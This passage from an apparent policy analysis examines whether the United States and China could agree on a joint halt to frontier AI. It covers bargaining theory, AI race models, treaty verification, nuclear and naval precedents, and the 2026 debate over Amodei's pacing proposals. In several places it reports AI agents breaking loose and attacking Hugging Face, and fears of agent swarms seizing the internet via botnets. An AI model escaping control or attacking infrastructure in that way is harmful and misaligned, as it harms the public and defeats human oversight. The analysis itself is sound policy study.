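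The recommendation that the United States move as fast as possible while denying China chips, tools and talent would also make American warnings less credible. A Chinese official who read it and then received an American proposal for a joint halt would have reason to see the proposal as one more way to keep China behind.

Washington gives up the least under a joint halt, and Beijing gives up the least under a separate one, so the proposal each country finds most attractive is also the weakest evidence of its motives. If each opens with the rule that suits it, as negotiators usually do, the exchange may leave both more suspicious, even if both are truly worried about AI.

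The demands made before the September talks show what Beijing might accept as evidence. According to the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster CCTV said in a post that Washington should first show that its rules bind its own companies. CCTV called on the United States to investigate those companies, publish how they identify dangerous models and submit them to third-party audits.

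The center thinks the United States has already met much of this demand. Washington had restricted the release of some American models while leaving Chinese open-weight ones alone, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier AI models from January 2028. But the federal government had not published its framework for reviewing new American models. A restriction that costs American companies money could be good evidence of sincerity, but only if Chinese officials can see what it requires.

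### Where the numbers stop helping

The exercise is useful mainly for comparing offers, since officials don't assign percentages to each other's sincerity and would probably disagree about them if they tried. However sincere an official thinks the other side is at first, an offer that an opportunist would hate to make should raise that estimate more than one an opportunist would make gladly.

Dividing leaders into sincere and opportunistic also oversimplifies how governments work. An American president might both fear automated AI research and want to stay ahead of China. Some advisers might care only about the danger and others only about the race, while the company that declares the crossing must also consider its investors. China's government could be just as divided. When motives are this mixed, an offer that requires sacrifice shows that fear outweighs ambition for now, but that could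 change during a long halt.

A follower with good reason to distrust the leader's motives would still be wrong to ignore its warning, which may be true. Suppose Chinese officials know for certain that the United States is an opportunist. They think it would announce a real crossing 90 percent of the time, and would falsely announce one 40 percent of the time when nothing had happened. If they initially put the chance of a crossing at 50 percent, the announcement should raise their estimate to 69 percent.

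The Center for American Progress argues that the two countries need self-interest, not mutual trust, to begin serious talks. That standard is reasonable for talks, which commit neither side to much, but a joint halt would require the follower to give up months of progress because of a test in the other country's laboratory. The follower would need good evidence that the system exists and is dangerous, though it wouldn't have to believe that the leader means well.

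Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, suggests honestly showing Chinese officials what Americans are observing. She considers the attack on Hugging Face the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Center for American Progress recommends giving China a technical briefing on the incident and taking questions. Chinese officials would have less reason to dismiss an account of American agents breaking loose than a forecast, because the account would embarrass the United States. Demonstrating an automated researcher would be even more convincing, but it might also teach Chinese laboratories how to build one.

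## When states accept limits that cost them more than their rivals

Chinese officials might believe an American warning and still refuse to stop, because a joint halt would leave the United States ahead. Governments have faced similar choices over battleships, nuclear tests and fissile material for bombs. Some accepted limits that favoured a rival, while others refused limits that looked similar.

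### How heavily a relative loss counts

The political scientist Joseph Grieco explained in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) why a state might turn down a deal that benefits it. No authority stands above states to protect them, so a partner that gains more today could be a stronger enemy tomorrow. In Grieco's formula, a deal is worth

**V − w(W − V)**

to a state that gains V while its partner gains W. The weight w shows how much the state cares about the difference. Grieco expected it to be small between old allies and large between adversaries, especially when the deal concerns security or when the state is already losing power.

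If the deal limits a dangerous technology, V is the disaster avoided minus the benefit forgone, and the relative loss is W − V. The state accepts if

**disaster avoided > benefit forgone + w × relative loss**

Suppose that avoiding the disaster is worth 20 points to the follower, that it forgoes 8 points of benefits under the halt, and that it ends up 10 points worse off than the leader. The follower multiplies that 10-point relative loss by w, which reflects how threatening it considers the leader. If w is 1, the total loss is 18 and the follower accepts the halt. If w is 1.5, the total loss is 23 and it refuses. Its answer changes at a w of 1.2, where the total loss equals the 20 points it gains from avoiding the disaster.

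If Chinese officials believe only half of what the leading power tells them about the danger, avoiding it is worth 10 points to them instead of 20, and they refuse at any w above 0.2.

One side's relative loss is the other's relative gain, so the condition also limits how lopsided a deal can be. Suppose both states value the avoided disaster at 20, forgo 8, and have a w of 1.5. Each can then tolerate a relative loss of just under 8. Both would accept a rule that favours either side by 5 points, but the disadvantaged state would reject one that favours its rival by 10. If w is 3, the limit falls to 4. Hostile states therefore need a more even bargain than friendly ones, even if they fear the same disaster equally.

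Robert Powell replied to Grieco in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In Powell's model, two states decide whether to cooperate, and either may later attack the other. Cooperation benefits both, but the one that gains more also becomes more likely to win a war. The other refuses to cooperate if its rival would lose little enough in a war to be tempted to attack, but both accept the unequal gains if the rival would lose more than it could win. A relative loss matters in the model only because the rival might later use its advantage to attack.

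On Grieco's account, then, w should fall as two countries become friendlier, while on Powell's it should fall as attack becomes less attractive, even if they remain enemies. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which would make war extremely destructive for both and should keep w fairly low. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences impenetrable. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system. China can tolerate a moderate gap in AI if Fearon is right, but only a very small one if he is wrong.

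The relative loss also depends on what would happen without the deal. Chinese officials who expect to close the gap would lose ground in a joint halt, but those who expect their chip shortage to widen it would gain. If the follower comes out 5 points better than the leader, its relative loss is −5, and giving that loss a weight (w) of 1.5 lowers the follower's total cost from 8 to 0.5, so mistrust of the leader becomes a reason to sign.

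The same reasoning applies to the leader. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil examines two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, along with data on agreements since 1850. He finds that restricting a technology early appeals only to unusually farsighted states that suspect their lead will be short-lived. The best moment for a halt might therefore be when Washington expects China to catch up and Beijing expects to fall further behind. Both could sign then, even though their expectations conflict.

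### A leader and a laggard in AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, expect uncertainty to help states agree on limits for a similar reason. A government that doesn't know whether it would win or lose a race has reason to limit the harm to the loser. Once one country has a large lead, its rivals will struggle to offer it enough to make it give up that lead, so limits should be easiest to agree on before anyone pulls far ahead. Leaders may also overestimate how long their lead will last, as President Truman did when he insisted that the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb.

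*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, presents a mathematical model of two states that accumulate discoveries in AI, with one a few discoveries ahead. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Every discovery brings a benefit in all later rounds. The leader keeps the whole benefit of discoveries that it alone knows, and the two states split the benefit of those that both know.

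Each discovery that advances the frontier has a fixed chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a reward every round and the loser a penalty. Neither state knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

The leading and trailing states can avoid the race through a deal in which the laggard stops its research. In return, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, the two race from then on. Under the deal, the laggard gets technology without paying for the research, while the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

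Whether a large gap helps depends mainly on how valuable ordinary advances in AI are:

| Value of ordinary AI advances | Effect of the gap |
|---|---|
| Low | A large gap makes restraint easier, because a distant laggard gives up |
| Middling, with very high stakes in winning | Only a middling gap allows a deal |
| Very high | No gap allows a deal |

In the middle case, ordinary advances are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. Both sides have a reason to agree to the deal when the gap between them is intermediate. If the gap is small, the laggard would rather try to win. If the gap is large, the laggard would accept the deal, but it poses so little threat that the leader would rather not share its discoveries.

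In Stafford and Trager's worked example, each state has a 40 percent chance of a discovery per round, and each advance at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of ending the race. A laggard one discovery behind would win an open race about 35 percent of the time. Its chance falls to 24 percent at two behind and 17 percent at three. Both states accept the deal only when the gap is two, because the laggard refuses at a gap of one and the leader refuses at three or more.

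Lower stakes can make a deal impossible. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard will accept the deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader will never offer it, because it no longer fears a race enough to make concessions to avoid one.

The rivalry between the United States and China looks most like the middle case, since AI already earns money in both countries and both expect a great deal from winning. A larger American lead might make Beijing more willing to accept restraint and Washington less willing to offer anything for it. But nobody knows whether a lead of seven months corresponds to one discovery or three. The model also assumes that both states are equally likely to make discoveries, whereas Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips. This shortage would lower the laggard's chance of winning at any given gap, so the leader would lose interest in a deal at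 a smaller lead. If the laggard could learn from the leader's AI models, that would have the opposite effect.

Under the deal, the leader keeps going until it reaches transformative AI, which the model represents as a prize and not as a danger. The results therefore explain when a follower might agree to stay behind, but not when a leader might agree to stop.

The follower's ability to race again also matters. If the leader simply paid the follower to stop, the gap would grow, and eventually the leader could stop paying without fear of a race. A follower that foresaw this might never agree. Under a joint halt the gap stays the same, so the follower can still threaten to resume. The threat would weaken if the leader kept adding chips faster than the follower during the halt.

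Research on nuclear programmes has found almost the opposite pattern. According to *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), a deal to stop a state from building nuclear weapons is most likely when its programme is either rudimentary or close to success. The difference probably comes from what a state risks by cheating. A state close to a bomb may face immediate attack, while the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model faces only a renewed race. Unless Washington were willing to attack Chinese data centres, its main threat would be to resume racing.

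A small gap also makes failure to agree more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety to win when they learn they are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A halt that lets the laggard catch up could remove one of its reasons for caution.

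### Inspections that reassure one side and expose the other

Even a balanced deal can fail because neither side can safely prove that it is complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that it helps an enemy attack. If one state needs more access than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both would prefer to stop arming. Coe and Vaynman study the arms races of the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

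Iraq shows that a state can have good reason to fear inspections. After the Gulf War, it had to let United Nations inspectors look for banned weapons. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that some of this information had helped the Pentagon choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. Saddam's secrecy convinced other governments that he was hiding weapons, but being open with inspectors would have made him easier to attack.

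AI makes this problem worse where the danger lies in software. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that an inspector can count the explosives in a warehouse without making them less powerful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once an enemy knows about it. If an American laboratory let foreign testers examine a model's hacking abilities, the testers might learn which flaws the model could exploit and repair them in their own systems.

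China would have other things to hide. A full inventory of its chips would show inspectors which restricted American chips its laboratories had obtained, and Washington could use the list to cut off the suppliers. The inventory would also reveal where China's most important data centres were and how far behind its laboratories were. China could accept an inspection much more easily if Washington learned only whether China was training a forbidden model, but it is hard to keep a list of chips from revealing more than that.

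Emery-Xu and colleagues think inspectors could enforce a simple ban on all computing above a certain scale more reliably than rules that separate acceptable from unacceptable uses. Encryption might also let a laboratory prove what it had done without showing how. But a rival would have to understand the verification system before trusting it, and that understanding could help the rival tamper with it.

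In 1946, the American Acheson–Lilienthal report on controlling atomic energy concluded that inspections alone could not provide security and proposed putting the dangerous work under an international body. The United States proposed a plan based on the report at the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The two countries later reached narrower agreements, including limits on nuclear tests.

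### China and the two test bans

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year, while Moscow, which feared spying, offered two or three.

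The compromise suited countries that already had nuclear weapons, but China had none and was preparing for its first test in the open air. On July 31, its government called the treaty "a big fraud" and accused the three powers of trying to protect their nuclear monopoly. The accusation had some basis. That month, President Kennedy had told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to stop China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested. China exploded its first bomb on October 16, 1964, 14 months after the signing.

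Standard counts show how much the trailing states would have given up:

| Country | Tests by the end of 1962 | Tests in total | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 715 | October 1990 |
| Britain | 23 | 45 | November 1991 |
| France | 6 | 210 | January 1996 |
| China | 0 | 45 | July 1996 |

About 70 percent of American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after 1962, so the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved the superpowers' testing underground without reducing it much. China carried out 23 of its 45 tests in the atmosphere, and the ban would have hindered it most while it was still learning to build a bomb.

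Hostility towards the United States doesn't fully explain China's refusal to sign, because France, an American ally, also refused and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. Britain was behind the superpowers too, but it signed. It had received American help with warhead design since 1958 and could test underground in Nevada. France and China had no such alternative, so they would have given up much more by signing.

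By the 1990s, China was again behind as states negotiated an end to testing, this time including underground tests. The United States held its last test in September 1992, after the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped. China carried out eight more. France resumed testing in September 1995 and exploded six devices by the following January. China held its last test on July 29, 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, the day it opened for signature.

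The treaty still favoured the United States, which had better computers for simulating explosions and data from more than 20 times as many tests. But China now had hydrogen bombs and missiles to carry them, and its final tests had helped it develop smaller warheads. It therefore had less to gain from further tests than in 1963. The American lead was also less threatening, because China could already retaliate against an attack.

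This fits Powell's explanation better than Grieco's. Relations were poor. In March 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two carrier groups to the area. If hostility alone determined w, China should have refused again, but its nuclear deterrent made the remaining gap easier to accept.

But China also faced other pressures to sign. Japan had frozen most of its grants to China in 1995 in protest at the tests, and many developing countries wanted a ban. Signing also restricted China less than it appeared to, because the treaty cannot take effect until certain countries, including China and the United States, ratify it, and neither of those two has. China has announced no test since 1996, though American officials have accused it of very small secret ones, which it denies.

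Verification was more acceptable than in 1963 because a worldwide network of sensors can detect most explosions without anyone entering the country that caused them. China still objected to inspections based on information from foreign spies and wanted any inspection to require broad support. Under the final text, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection.

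The four years between the last American and Chinese nuclear tests worked much like a catch-up halt, even though China never drew level. The United States stopped testing and let China continue until it had what it thought it needed. Washington could wait because a few more Chinese tests did little to weaken the American deterrent.

### What the trailing state received

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons required a more lasting sacrifice from states without nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that these states should not obtain them. Many of the states objected to a permanent rule that let only some countries have the bomb. According to Stafford and Trager, they accepted the treaty in 1968 only after the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers had reason to make concessions because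 several of the objectors could have built a bomb within about a decade.

Historians dispute how important that exchange was. Stafford and Trager cite one who argues that Washington never committed to helping states that gave up the bomb. Some studies also find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. India, which refused to sign, made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor supplied by Canada. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Many of those that have not built them also had a powerful ally to protect them, and China has no such ally in AI.

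Japan accepted an unequal limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. The treaty capped the total weight of battleships and similar large warships at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the British or American total but accepted 60 percent.

Those ten percentage points mattered because Japanese planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be one and a half times as large as the defender's. At 70 percent, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's, slightly too small to attack, but at 60 percent it would have been 1.67 times the size. As compensation, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The lack of strong bases nearby would have made it harder for a larger American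 fleet to attack Japan.

Japan also had a poor alternative to the treaty. The United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme in 1916, and Japan's navy already took nearly a third of the national budget. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, concluded that his country would fall further behind in a race, so under the acceptance condition Japan's relative loss from the treaty was probably negative. Washington also had a bargaining advantage, because its codebreakers had read telegrams showing that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent.

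The agreement didn't last. A second treaty extended limits to cruisers and other ships in 1930, and Japanese nationalists came to see the lower ratios as a humiliation. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and a war with the United States became easier to imagine. In 1934 Japan demanded an equal limit for all three leading navies. When the others refused, it gave notice that December that it would withdraw, and the first treaty expired at the end of 1936.

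Leaving the naval treaties improved Japan's position only briefly. In 1940, the US Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 percent, an increase Japan could not match. Katō had been right that Japan could not win a naval race, but by then its leaders wanted a fleet for expansion and thought they could win a short war. A government that accepts a ratio for its defence may reject it once its aims change.

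Governments have discussed a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, since the 1990s. Most proposals would stop new production but leave existing stocks alone. Pakistan says this would preserve India's larger stock, and it wants the treaty to cover existing material too. It has blocked negotiations since 2009 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has to agree.

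The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 180 warheads and Pakistan had 170 in January 2025, so their arsenals are nearly equal. Pakistan worries about what India could build later. India has a large stock of plutonium from power reactors that international inspectors don't monitor. Since 2008, it has also been able to import uranium for civilian reactors, which Pakistan argues frees more of India's own uranium for bombs. Powell's reasoning applies to these stocks because their importance depends on how quickly India could turn them into usable force.

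Japan received a concession that reduced the military value of its rivals' advantage, and its treaty allowed withdrawal with two years' notice. The production ban offers Pakistan nothing comparable, and blocking it lets Pakistan keep adding to its stock. The United States, Russia, Britain and France can support the ban more easily because they have already stopped producing the material for weapons, having accumulated more than they need.

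### How far the comparison holds for AI

A halt on AI training would let the United States keep any automated researcher it had already built, much as a ban on producing fissile material would let India keep its plutonium. China could then raise nearly the same objection as Pakistan, that the agreement would preserve its rival's lead. The best American response might be to accept a limit on using the system, just as the freeze on Pacific bases limited what the larger American fleet could do.

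The nuclear cases also suggest that a trailing state can accept a gap once it has enough to protect itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the superpowers could agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because, once each could survive an attack and strike back, another warhead added little. It is unclear whether AI has a similar point beyond which further gains matter little. If every improvement in automated research makes the next one easier, a small advantage may keep growing in value. China would then have more reason to fear a gap in AI than it had to fear the nuclear gap in 1996.

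Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, but the major powers had a better deterrent in nuclear weapons. That same year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which didn't work well at the time. The United States withdrew once the defences looked more promising.

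The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest to an exception, since battleships were among the most powerful weapons of their time. But it restricted the number of ships in each navy more than improvements to them, and navies could shift money to aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines. Simulations likewise replaced some of what scientists had learned from nuclear tests. A country that stops training more capable AI can improve its use of existing models, but that may not make up for not having a better one.

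Negotiators on both sides also knew what they were exchanging when they argued over whether Japan should have 60 or 70 percent of the American tonnage. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One-tenth of a seven-month lead is three weeks, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's index value for a single Chinese model.

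*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet–American nuclear rivalry, which involved many negotiations, to a nineteenth-century naval race in which neither Britain nor France tried to negotiate limits. One possible reason it examines for the difference is whether the rivals measured their strength by comparing equivalent forces. Capability benchmarks don't yet provide a measure that both Washington and Beijing accept. Chips are easier to count, but a ratio for compute would miss better algorithms and anything a country copied from its rival.

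A thief can copy a trained model without taking it from its owner, which was not possible with a battleship. Followers also learn from models they can use legally. The leader would therefore find it hard to preserve a fixed ratio in AI, even if both countries obeyed the treaty. This makes a limit less attractive to the leader and less burdensome for the follower than a comparison with warships would suggest.

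A limit on AI would also end faster than the naval limits did. Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty, and its battleship *Yamato*, begun in 1937, took four years to build, so other navies had time to respond. Finke recommends a notice period of only four months for an AI agreement, and a country that already had a data centre and had secretly prepared a training run could pull ahead even sooner.

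*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) argues that uncertainty and differences in material capacity make cooperation especially difficult when a technology is new. The nuclear test bans suggest that time can help, since China rejected one in 1963 and accepted another in 1996. But by then China had carried out 45 tests of its own, which the rest of the world disliked but could tolerate. If the halt trigger is an automated researcher that neither country can control, letting the trailing power build one before it signs could cause the disaster that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

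## The dispute of September 2026 over slowing AI

In September 2026, the head of an American AI company called on the industry to slow down. The plan proposed limits that the United States and China would eventually share while the United States stayed ahead, and officials in Beijing and Washington responded within days. This was the closest real test of how the two countries would react to a shared halt trigger, though no government was offering one and the plan did not involve stopping training.

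### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12. One reason he gave for writing it was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

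He wanted companies to slow down, which he called pacing, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

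In the plan's first step, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators much the same access as an employee, including desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express. Government supervisors already work inside some banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

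Amodei's condition was that pacing should give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In a passage that WYSO quotes, he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. According to The Indian Express, he argued that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories were free to advance. He therefore wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling, renting chips in foreign data centres, model theft and unauthorised distillation.

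He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. They could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. More ambitious agreements might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

The order of these steps matters a great deal to China. If both countries halved their speed today, Chinese laboratories would need 14 months instead of seven to reach the leader's present position. If they first fell 18 months behind, the middle of the range Anthropic hopes to secure with tighter controls, they would need 36 months at half speed. More effective controls would therefore make a later agreement less attractive to Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't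 just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

### Beijing's answers

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call that weekend. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on Monday, September 14, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest, and that all parties should work together on AI.

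State media were more specific. A Global Times editorial on Sunday called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday, a China Daily editorial called the push "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial argued that curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the Americans were now trying to restrict software. It compared the three executives to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

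The China Daily editorial rejected Amodei's terms but supported discussing AI safety with Americans. It called for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the AI talks planned for later that month.

It is less clear whether the commerce ministry answered the essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". WYSO's account, from the American broadcaster NPR, says the ministry was responding instead to the warning about distillation that American security agencies had issued a few days before. The foreign ministry's statement is therefore a safer guide to the government's view of the essay.

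Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, told Global Times that Amodei accepts that pacing will require China's cooperation but openly seeks to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

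Suspicion of Anthropic's motives predated the essay. In early June the company had called on major laboratories around the world to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. That objection concerns commercial motives and would apply equally to a plan that never mentioned China.

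### How far the two countries shared a fear

On the day the foreign ministry criticised Amodei, an official Chinese standards body released an updated AI safety framework. According to The Straits Times, it describes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction may exceed what people can anticipate and control. The Standardisation Administration of China wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The framework probably took months to prepare, so Chinese regulators had apparently come to the same worry independently of Amodei's essay, which was only two days old.

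China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published a warning of his own on Sunday. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. The excerpts WYSO quotes mostly concern foreign use of AI. Chen wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He said foreign spy agencies were using AI to harvest Chinese data, and he accused certain nations of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

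The framework and Chen's essay therefore give Beijing different reasons to worry, with opposite effects on its willingness to stop. A government that fears a system nobody controls has more to gain from a halt, but one that fears a powerful system under American control has more to lose if the halt leaves the Americans ahead. Amodei's essay combines the same two kinds of fear, since he warned about AI escaping control and about China taking the lead.

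By September 14, both countries had named recursive self-improvement as a danger, but Beijing still rejected the plan. Agreeing on the danger was not enough to secure Beijing's support while each country also saw the other as part of it.

### The opposite suspicion in Washington

American politicians objected that slowing down would hand China the lead. President Trump said on September 14 that calls for his administration to step in were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to eclipse the United States. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not impose a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent thought the laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead was also important. Amodei himself told CBS News that his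 "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

Amodei had proposed pacing, not the moratorium that Johnson rejected. Trump's objection is weaker against a moderate slowdown than against a long or deep one. Based on the earlier figures for chips and copying, American laboratories could give up half their compute and still lead by roughly three to five months.

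Critics in Washington and Beijing focused on how Amodei's plan would hurt their own country and gave little weight to how it would hurt the other. Trump and Johnson warned about a slowdown as if Amodei had not tied it to chip controls that would hold China back, so in Washington the plan could look like a surrender to China. Ma dismissed the slowdown as talk and saw only an attempt to keep China from narrowing the gap.

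### What the two governments agreed instead

The governments kept talking despite the quarrel. Beijing had confirmed in May that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session during the September trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published a week after the newspaper's editorial against Amodei, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

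Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House then announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold their next high-level exchange by November (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

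By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

On November 16, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Amodei had asked for this in a September essay, but the essay probably didn't cause it. American officials were already investigating possible chip smuggling, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

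Trump and Xi nevertheless met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official summary of the meeting did not address the chip rules. Trump said it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but he added that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same trip, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

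The most definite result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

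The two sides then scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far, their governments have agreed only to measures that don't slow either country's progress in AI. Exchanging warnings and testing methods does not change the American lead, and neither does keeping a human in charge of weapons.

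### Speed limits in the November essay

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for Congress. The law would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the speed limit as a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.

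Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter wait. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Suppose that an American laboratory finishes a new model every four months and has to wait 90 days before its researchers can use it. They would use each model from when it was three months old until it was seven months old, when the next one became available. If the laboratory had a seven-month lead, their tools would range from four months ahead of the newest Chinese model to level with it. Under the 14-day rule, the tools would never be more than about four and a half months old, so they would always be at least two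 and a half months ahead.

The longer wait would therefore remove much of the American advantage in research tools without improving China's tools. Under the nine-month restriction that the AI Futures Project suggested, American researchers' tools would be nine to 13 months old, always two to six months behind the newest Chinese model.

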